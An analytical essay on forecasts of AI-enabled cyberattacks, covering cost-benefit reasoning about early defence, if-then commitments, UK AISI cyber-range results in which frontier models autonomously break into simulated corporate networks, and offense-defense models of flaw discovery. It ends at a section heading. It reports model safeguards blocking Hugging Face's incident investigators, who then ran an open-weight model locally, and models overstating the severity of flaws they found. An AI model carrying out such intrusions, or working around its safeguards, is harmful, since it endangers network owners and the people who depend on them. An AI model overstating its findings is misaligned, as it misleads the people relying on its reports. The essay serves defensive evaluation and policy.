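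Some of the new predictions have dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that in October many people at a small conference expected AI to make the internet severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Amodei's forecast about a swarm has about the same deadline. If in October 2027 the internet still works much as it does now, that should count against these forecasters more than a failed warning with no deadline would.

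### Lee's middle position

Lee doesn't fully agree with either side. He says in Adevărul that things aren't as bad as people like to imagine, but worse than most people realise. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, another account of the *Financial Times* analysis, counts him among many specialists who think AI leaders' talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from the AI-assisted crime and warfare already happening.

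Lee nevertheless agrees with Amodei that people will die. He worries about human attackers who target the computers that run industrial machinery. In 2017 hackers linked to Russia targeted the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they could have caused a major accident if their program hadn't unexpectedly shut the plant down. Lee thinks groups with years of experience from such operations can feed what they learned into a model and attack on a larger scale. A fatal explosion at one plant would fall far short of the working threshold for a catastrophe, so Lee could be right about the deaths even if the optimists are right that security won't collapse.

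His complaint about distraction is harder to judge. Separating a water plant's controls from its office network would help against a criminal using Claude, and probably against a runaway swarm too. Fear of the swarm does harm if it diverts money from such defenses, but it could also lead a utility to pay for them.

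## The case for acting on warning signs before the forecast is settled

The third view in this debate is that defenders should act on warning signs before they know whether a catastrophe is coming. It may be impossible to prove that one is coming until it arrives, and good defences take time to build, so a defender who waits for proof may start too late. Some defences are also worth having even if the catastrophe never comes. For example, the managers of a water utility can separate its pump controls from its office network without first deciding whether Amodei is right about swarms.

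The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers concede that precautions are more likely to backfire when the evidence is thin, but they don't think waiting for conclusive evidence is viable when the harm would be severe. They are still willing to put off addressing some risks until more is known, because they expect research to reveal those risks in time.

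That expectation is doubtful in computer security, where defenders are slow. The policy group Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully repair a flaw that CISA lists as known to be under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws from its Project Glasswing searches to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some of those reports were only weeks old, so the share patched should rise, but several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A utility that has to replace a control system or hire its first security specialist needs much longer than it takes to patch a single flaw.

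### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, two months after the Five Eyes agencies' statement, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that begins "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories predict that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. They also see an opportunity in those months, because current models can already help defenders repair weaknesses that have built up for years.

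The signatories ask every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, check that the fixes work, and put other controls around any system it can't patch without interrupting an essential service. They ask security companies to help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools, and to judge progress by how many organisations they protect and how quickly attacks are contained. They want governments to pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, and AI developers to supply models, funding and training.

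The letter predicts more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, but not a catastrophe, so someone who expects strain without collapse could sign it. That helps explain the long list of names, but it also makes the list weak evidence of how many signatories expect a disaster. Axios adds that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments.

The signatories also don't sort their requests by cost. They ask firms both to turn on strong authentication and to replace old systems, which costs much more. They want firms to treat the work as an incident that takes precedence over everything except critical business operations. Few firms could keep that up for long, so firms and governments still have to decide which requests to meet now and which can wait.

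### When acting now beats waiting

For any proposed measure, let *p* be the probability of a serious attack if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. Someone who never acts should expect to lose p × L. Someone who acts pays C and should still expect to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is therefore better than never acting when

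p × e × L > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would cost $100 billion, and that a $2 billion programme would prevent 30 per cent of the damage. The programme's expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × $100 billion, or $3 billion, which is more than it costs. It is worth funding even though there is a 90 per cent chance that no attack would come, and most of the damage would still happen if one did.

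Under this rule, a 10 per cent chance of losing $30 billion is as bad as losing $3 billion for certain. People who buy insurance don't see it that way, and a government that wants to avoid ruin could reasonably pay somewhat more than the rule allows.

But a government that doesn't act now can usually still act later. Suppose it waits a year before deciding, and by then knows whether the threat is real, meaning that the attack will eventually come if nobody acts. Suppose also that, if the threat is real, the attack has a 20 per cent chance of coming during that year, and that the programme would work equally well if it started later.

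Acting now costs $2 billion plus an expected loss of $7 billion, for a total of $9 billion. If the government waits, there is a 2 per cent chance (10 per cent of 20 per cent) that the attack comes during the year and does the full $100 billion of damage, which adds $2 billion to the expected cost. There is also an 8 per cent chance that the threat turns out to be real but the attack hasn't come yet. The government then pays the $2 billion and still loses $70 billion, which adds 0.08 × $72 billion, or $5.76 billion. In the remaining 90 per cent of cases it pays nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of $7.76 billion, which is less than the cost of acting now. If the programme cost only $0.5 billion, acting now would be slightly cheaper.

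| Expected cost, in billions of dollars (illustration) | Programme costs 2 | Programme costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10 | 10 |
| Act now | 9 | 7.5 |
| Wait a year, then act only if the threat is real | 7.76 | 7.64 |

The result flips because waiting carries the same expected loss in both columns but saves less when the programme costs less. Waiting gives up the programme's protection during the year, which is worth 0.02 × 0.3 × 100, or $0.6 billion. It also gives the government a 92 per cent chance of never paying for the programme, which is worth $1.84 billion if the programme costs $2 billion but only $0.46 billion if it costs $0.5 billion. The break-even price is about $650 million.

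Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, first worked out the value of waiting before developing land irreversibly. They showed that the chance of learning more strengthens the case for postponing the development. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay keeps the land intact in Arrow and Fisher's problem, but delaying a computer security measure saves money while leaving systems open to harm that may be just as irreversible, such as the theft of medical records. Because acting and waiting can both have consequences that nobody can undo, there is reason to prefer measures that can be stopped, such as a monitoring contract that a hospital can cancel next year, over a control system that it has to keep for twenty years.

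Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive with time whatever anyone decided. That assumption matters here, because if the government learned nothing during the year and so paid for the programme at the end anyway, waiting would cost 9.56 and acting now would be better. Real evidence would probably fall between these cases. A quiet year wouldn't prove that the threat was imaginary, and a utility might learn more about its own weaknesses by starting the work than by waiting for news.

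The assumption that later action works equally well looks even less realistic. If a late start cut the share of damage prevented from 30 per cent to 10, waiting would cost $9.36 billion, again more than acting now. But the government may be able to prevent that loss of effectiveness by preparing. If spending $0.3 billion now on drills, standby contracts and a list of the most important systems kept the later programme fully effective, preparing and then waiting would cost $8.06 billion, less than either acting now or waiting unprepared. In this example, the government should therefore take the cheap measures now and the expensive ones when an agreed warning sign appears.

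A measure's ordinary benefits can also offset much of its cost. If the $2 billion programme also saved $1.5 billion in everyday ransomware losses, its net cost would be $0.5 billion, and the government should start it at once. If it saved more than $2 billion, it would be justified even without a forecast of catastrophe.

The same arithmetic shows that people can disagree widely about the forecast and still agree on what to do. An optimist might put the chance of a real threat at 2 per cent and a pessimist at 20. On the original assumptions, both should spend $2 billion on a measure only once they know the threat is real, and both should pay at once for an equally effective measure that costs $100 million. They disagree only about measures that cost between about $120 million and $1.4 billion. Different assumptions would move that range, but the optimist can still agree to some measures without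 accepting the pessimist's probability.

### Naming the trigger in advance

A promise to act later is easy to forget or reinterpret. Holden Karnofsky describes one remedy, which he helped develop in 2023, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An AI developer or a regulator decides in advance which protections a model will need if it has a particular dangerous ability. If it does, the developer delays release, or even further development, until those protections are ready. Karnofsky presents this as a compromise between people who think a dangerous ability is imminent and people who think it may never come. If it is imminent, protections should follow soon, and if it never comes, developers should have to do little more than test for it.

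His worked example is about advice on making weapons, but he also counts cyberoffence among the risks that such commitments could cover. A later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six abilities that might warrant such commitments.

In the first paper he explains how a commitment would work. The first step is to name the ability that would trigger action. Developers can't run the ideal test, which would let people try to cause the harm with the model's help, so they give the model easier tasks instead. A model that fails these tasks probably can't help cause the harm. Passing them doesn't prove that it can, but a commitment can include a buffer, so that developers must put the mitigations in place when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability.

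For computer security, the length of the buffer should depend on how long defenders need. Aspen Digital reports that the UK's AI Security Institute judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to be four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, a water utility that needs nine months to install a defence, and starts when the first closed model acquires a dangerous ability, would still be two to five months from finishing when anyone could download a model with the same ability. The trigger would have to be an earlier sign, such as a model getting through most of the stages of an intrusion on a cyber range.

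Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments suit risks that people can prevent, but work poorly when harm builds up through many smaller incidents. Cybersecurity involves both kinds of harm. A trigger makes sense for a worm that could disable thousands of hospitals at once, but less sense for a steady rise in ransomware, because no single month's figures would show when to act. Ransomware requires the continuous work that the August letter recommends.

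Another weakness of the commitments is that they give a company an incentive to find that its models haven't crossed certain lines. Karnofsky experienced this at Anthropic, which he joined in January 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had been one of the best-known examples of such commitments, and he led the February 2026 revision that dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that declaring a model to have crossed some of these lines could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive.

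He also thinks it was a mistake to expect one clear line between low and high risk. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it.

One critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In the same discussion, Karnofsky answered a different complaint, that his position had changed. He wrote that his earlier work had presented such commitments as a route to government policy and had not focused on voluntary action. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* says that AI models have already done, or nearly done, what people in 2020 would have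 named as reasons to stop. That is hard to check because the 2020 commitment is hypothetical, and this difficulty is a good reason to write triggers down early.

Someone who wouldn't bear the burden of the response should judge whether the trigger has been met. The response should also be feasible, because a company that would have to stop work for years has a strong incentive to conclude that the trigger hasn't been met. Karnofsky now prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. A government could meet both conditions by committing to pay for emergency repairs at water utilities when an independent institute reports a certain test result, although it could still refuse to pay.

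### Precautions that create risks

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. A weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

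Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids everything. He thinks the rule seems workable only because people overlook some of the dangers.

The investigation at Hugging Face illustrates his point. AI companies sensibly train their models to refuse requests that look like hacking. According to Aspen Digital, these safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the break-in, so they had to run GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. No company could have obeyed both a strict rule against helping possible attackers, which would have kept the safeguards on, and an equally strict rule against leaving victims without help, which would have switched them off.

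Sunstein's objection defeats the strong principle but not the decision rule, provided that C includes the harm a precaution might do. Suppose that hurrying patches onto every system under the $2 billion programme carried a 3 per cent chance of a $50 billion outage. That would add $1.5 billion to the expected cost, bringing it to $3.5 billion against a benefit of $3 billion, and the government should reject the programme or slow it down. Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. He asks for a "wide viewscreen", so that regulators consider the risks on every side.

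He also warns that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and that they focus on a terrible outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. Both habits could lead a government to overspend on defending against whichever kind of attack was last in the news. Stating before an incident what would trigger action, and what that action would cost, offers some protection against this.

### Tiny probabilities and repeated alarms

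With realistic limits on the loss, multiplying probability by loss justifies less spending than people might expect. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, the rule allows spending up to $30 million on a measure that would prevent 30 per cent of the loss. Without such limits, the rule can seem to justify any expense, because someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh the cost of preventing it, however unlikely it is.

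Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented cyber disaster is one in a million or one in a thousand, and at one in a thousand the same rule allows $30 billion. People also rarely know how well a measure would work against an attack nobody has seen. A government that multiplies guesses like these can get whatever answer it wants. The case for early action is much stronger when it rests on probabilities that evidence can raise or lower, and on measures that bring ordinary benefits whether or not the guess is right.

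Repeated warnings can also lead people to ignore later ones. Karnofsky expects that if one company paused in the grey zone, others would mostly see it as "crying wolf". Even correctly judged warnings can fail many times in a row. If forecasters gave ten independent warnings, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true, there would be a 35 per cent chance that all ten failed, and their audience might well ignore the eleventh.

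Stating a warning's probability and deadline helps keep a 10 per cent chance from being mistaken for a prediction. The August letter gives no probability, and its only deadline is "the coming months". Its signatories also don't say how few attacks would prove them wrong, so if 2027 is quiet, people may remember the letter as another false alarm. The harm done by a mistaken warning also depends on the measures people take. A hospital that tightened its passwords has still gained something, while a company that halted its main product for a year has mostly lost money. Karnofsky is worried about responses like the company's, and his worry applies much less to ones like the hospital's.

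### Warnings from people who sell the remedy

Most of the security companies that signed the letter already sell AI security products, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). OpenAI also has one, called Daybreak. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that a developer who releases stronger models while warning of disaster within months can be viewed cynically, "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers".

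The conflict of interest is a good reason to give the letter little weight as evidence about *p*. Visa, Mastercard and Citigroup also signed, and they have less to gain from selling security products, but signing committed them to nothing. The letter would have been more persuasive if the AI developers had promised to pay for repairs at a thousand small water utilities. That would have shown that they believed their own forecast, and the repairs would have done some good even if the forecast was wrong.

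Gallagher accepts the letter's technical premise but doubts its optimism, because he thinks repair in critical infrastructure is "glacial". If he is right, AI tools for finding flaws will help a power station less than their sellers suggest, and the station's managers should spend more on limiting what an intruder can reach.

A seller's interest is less of a reason to doubt that a particular measure works, because buyers can check that for themselves. Several of the letter's recommendations, such as giving each employee access only to the systems they need, don't require buying an AI product. A hospital manager who ignores everything the signatories say about the coming months could still find restricting access worthwhile, because it also limits what an ordinary thief can do with a stolen password.

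## Do results in tests carry over to real networks?

How much a hospital or government should spend now on defences depends partly on how likely a serious attack is. The most direct evidence of what AI models can do to a network comes from attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built several. Around 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every run they completed. But that range represented a fictional company's network, and nobody was defending it.

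### What a range measures

Evaluators used to rely mostly on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Models' success rate on short, apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026 Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the AI Security Institute's expert-level puzzles, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

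Ghanem (2025) argues in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* for moving on from these puzzles because they are unrealistic and too simple, and hardly represent defenders who monitor a network. A model that solves them may still get lost in a long attack, as agents did until early 2026.

As AISI describes it, experts make a cyber range by building a network of machines and services with a chain of vulnerabilities that starts where an attacker first gets access. They then see how far along the chain an agent gets without help. This measures whether an agent can carry out an attack when a route exists, but not how often such routes exist in real companies.

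### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company's small, weakly defended network. It has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts in April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the range three times. It was still improving as it approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have helped. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so the failure isn't evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

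In May, a later saved version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the model also completed the industrial range.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions had a 45 per cent chance of finishing each attempt, a gap of three or more completed attempts would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The improvement could also be real but small. If an agent had to succeed at all 32 steps, and the steps were independent, it would need a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step to finish 30 per cent of its attempts and 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. Agents can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a small improvement in skill can greatly improve results on a long chain of steps.

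OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is better evidence of a general advance. It became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step cyber ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the ability wasn't limited to one developer's models.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next notable range, Zero Energy, simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The goal was to recover a stored form of the research network's administrator password, and the designers planted no route to it. The NCSC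 reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the median times and costs come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
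|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI excluded a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem had cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed Mythos Preview on the easier range.

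Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is still high. But the models attacked the same network every time, that of Zero Energy. The runs show how reliably a model can break into that network, but they provide almost no evidence about how many other companies' networks it could break into.

The result is still surprising, because AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. An agent that kept trying on The Last Ones was looking for a route that certainly existed, whereas the two Astra models had to find weaknesses in Zero Energy that its designers didn't know about. AISI's staff saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on the earlier ranges.

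### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI also tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can finish without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI estimated in December 2025 that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for some cyber tasks. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year.

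At the December rate, with task length doubling every eight months, a model that could manage 20-hour tasks in April would be followed by one that could manage 31-hour tasks in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy probably takes an expert longer than 31 hours, but it is hard to say how much longer, because nobody knew a route through it beforehand. The result is a good reason to think the doubling time is now shorter than eight months, but it isn't enough to calculate a new one.

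AISI wrote that there is "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But a few months of fast progress aren't much evidence that it will continue. Any doubling time is also based on performance in tests, so flaws in the tests affect it too.

### What the tests leave out

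The biggest omission is defenders, as Zero Energy had no security staff and no AI system to respond to an intrusion. Attacks therefore look easier than they would be against a company that watches its network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also expects such attacks to be detectable, according to Diario TI, though detection helps only if somebody reacts in time.

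Judging by the median times, a team that noticed GPT-6.2 Astra at the start and removed it within 15 hours would have stopped about half of the runs. A firm that left Friday evening's alerts until Monday morning might well have found the attack finished. Attackers who tried to stay hidden would probably take longer than the models did, since the models did not need to avoid detection.

Alias Robotics, a security company, ran AI attackers against an automated defender that changed the network's rules during the attack. The company's *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent. Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in automated defence. Even if the figures are accurate, such a wide range means that the benefit of active defence depends heavily on the particular network and defender.

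AISI's trends report also notes that its ranges don't penalise agents for setting off alerts, so an agent can try one noisy method after another. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5 per cent chance that someone would notice the agent and shut it out. An agent that otherwise made no mistakes would finish only 19 per cent of the time. Leaving out this risk again biases the results towards the attacker. An agent with a reason to be quiet might learn to be, but these tests can't measure how well.

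AISI also ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber help, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through, but a long attack needs many requests to succeed, and OpenAI monitors suspicious accounts. So the Zero Energy results overstate what a criminal with a subscription could do, but not what someone could do with a stolen copy, or what the developer's own agents could do in a test without safeguards, as at Hugging Face.

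The models also started closer to the goal than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no passwords. Getting in is a large part of a real attack. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through public-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts or remote services, according to the NCSC figures in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. We learn little from the Zero Energy runs about whether a model could have got in by any of those routes.

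On the other hand, specialists had spent five months on this small network, and AISI's own review still missed the mistake. A company that has been adding machines for twenty years probably has more mistakes like it.

The disorder of real networks could help either the attacker or the defender. Most companies use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked, and an agent might waste days searching thousands of machines that are no use to it. But real networks also have forgotten computers, weak passwords and old software. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Horne, his chief executive, blames "years of technical debt and the failure to implement even basic cyber protections" for the gaps that AI is exposing. For the many organisations with such gaps, the disorder probably favours the attacker.

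Some smaller choices made Zero Energy easier. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patch issued since September. Missing recent patches isn't far from ordinary practice, since the median time to fix a flaw already under attack is 43 days. Other choices made the range harder. The models couldn't look anything up on the internet, and no human expert guided them.

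AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for a network like Zero Energy, where more money or better tools would only improve the models' results. It would be wrong to apply it to attacks on a company with a good security team, because the team could lower the success rate.

### Evidence from real systems

Synthetic tests give only a limited understanding of real-world performance, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and NCSC, June 2026). A few evaluators have therefore tested models on real systems.

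When AISI tested several models on its own live systems, the models found and exploited critical flaws that were previously unknown. The most capable models combined several flaws to move between systems and reach data they weren't authorised to see. This is the strongest evidence that the skill carries over to real networks, because those systems weren't built as a test. But when the models analysed source code, an experienced engineer found that many of the flaws they reported were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit in practice. An attacker would waste time on such reports, but wouldn't need many of them to be right.

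Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium and 39 per cent of the hard. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any elite challenges. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people aren't good at judging how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

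Astra was two to four and a half times as successful as Sol by Irregular's measure, but on Zero Energy Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. These results are consistent if Zero Energy is a long chain of steps, because a moderate gain in skill can then turn constant failure into constant success. Irregular's figures are therefore a better guide to how much the models improved, and they show that Astra still couldn't break many real targets.

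Haigh thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, according to Help Net Security. The evidence supports that, but the share could be 1 per cent or 50. Even 1 per cent would matter to an attacker who can try every firm. At $168 an attempt, trying 1,000 firms would cost $168,000, or $16,800 for each of the ten networks compromised. For now, safeguards should keep most criminals from buying attacks at that price.

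### When anyone could download such a model

Those safeguards stop mattering once an open-weight model has the same ability. In July 2026, AISI used cyber tasks and simulated networks to estimate that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The open models were also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

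If the July estimate holds, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh, who uses a lag of four to six months, also expects this in 2027.

AISI warns against using its estimate in quite this way. The estimate covers progress up to February 2026, and AISI says it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Evaluators can measure a lag only after the slower model has caught up, so the figure describes how fast older abilities spread. The next gap could be much longer if the recent jumps depended on computing power or training methods that the makers of open-weight models lack, or shorter if those makers have learned from what the leading companies did.

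Evaluators can check this easily. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, so if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should have matched it between August and November. If the best open-weight models of December still finish fewer than three attempts in ten, the lag has grown, and defenders have more time than Haigh thinks.

They need the time, because AISI reported the Zero Energy result about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By the July estimate, that left one to four months before anyone could download a similar model.

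A trigger based on solving Zero Energy would therefore have come too late for slow organisations. It would also have come without warning, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model, never solved the range and its successor always did. Partial progress would show up earlier, but it's harder to measure on a range with no planted route, because there are no listed steps to count. AISI could measure it by naming intermediate goals, such as obtaining a first password or reaching the management network.

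### A test that would settle the dispute

Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will isolate its networks from each other more strongly, and that AISI will start models both outside and inside it. This should deal with the head start, but people can still say that one simulated company isn't like the others.

A more decisive test would use real organisations. A government could pick 60 at random, including hospitals, councils and water utilities, and get their permission. An agent with no safeguards would start from the internet, without any passwords, and try to reach a harmless marker placed by the organisers on an important system. The security staff would work as usual, without knowing the date of the test. Human testers would attack the same organisations with the same time limit, and the organisers would record whether and how soon anyone noticed each intrusion.

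Before the test, each side would have to say which result would change its mind. If the agent reached the marker in 20 of the 60 organisations before staff stopped it, nobody could reasonably argue that ranges exaggerate the danger to ordinary networks. If it failed everywhere, the true share of vulnerable organisations would probably be below 5 per cent. That would count heavily against the claim that most organisations are already defenceless against such models, but an attacker who made thousands of attempts would still find victims. The comparison with human testers would show whether AI has added a new danger or only found existing weaknesses for less money.

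Some organisations would refuse to take part, and those that agreed might be better protected than the rest, so the test could understate the danger. The agent might also damage something, so for a hospital or a power station the organisers would have to use a copy of the network, which would lack some of the disorder that makes real networks worth testing. Running the model 60 times would come to about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, far less than the organisers would spend on persuading 60 organisations to take part.

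## Does faster discovery of flaws help defenders or attackers?

A model that can break into a network like Zero Energy can also look for the same weaknesses for the network's owner. If attackers and defenders both get better at searching, it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment on both sides tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later.

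They compare defence to a wall along a border. Invaders can walk around half a wall, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. Similarly, someone attacking software needs a flaw that the defender hasn't found. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws that nobody is fixing. But a program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps searching eventually finds nearly all of them, leaving few for the attacker to find alone.

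In their model, the attacker's expected number of secret flaws is the number the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, that is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

where A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, the attacker's stock rises to 250 when each side has found half of the flaws, and falls to zero when the defender has found them all.

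The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't change the basic pattern. The model also assumes that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, which is true only if someone writes a patch and everyone installs it.

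### Why installation decides the outcome

Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability 1 − exp(−x), where x is its search effort. Unlike in the original model, new flaws become harder to find as fewer remain. An effort of 0.69 finds half the flaws, and an effort of 3 finds 95 per cent. The table gives the number of flaws that attackers could use in this hypothetical program.

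| Search effort on each side | Defenders fix every flaw they find, everywhere | Defenders fix 60 per cent | Defenders fix none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.69 | 250 | 350 | 500 |
| 3 | 47 | 408 | 950 |

At low search effort, repairs make little difference because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. At an effort of 3, attackers have 47 usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find, but 408 if defenders fix only 60 per cent. At that rate, the attackers' stock peaks at about 417 and then stays above 400 however hard both sides search, because defenders know about those flaws and haven't repaired them. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, the stock never falls, so in this example the later phase that favours defenders never arrives.

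The last column, which describes an organisation that never installs patches, understates how many flaws attackers could use against it. If attackers also studied the patches, and so learned of every flaw the defenders had found, they could use 181 flaws at an effort of 0.1 instead of the 95 they had found themselves, so the defenders' search would have made this organisation less safe.

A head start helps defenders, though again it helps most where people install the fixes. If defenders search with an effort of 3 while attackers are still at 0.69, attackers have 25 usable flaws when defenders fix everything they find, and 215 when they fix 60 per cent of it.

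Automation could also change which flaws each side finds. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. They therefore call the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous. In the long run, they think automation would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. However, AI also helps people write more software, which brings new flaws.

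### The firms that got Mythos Preview first

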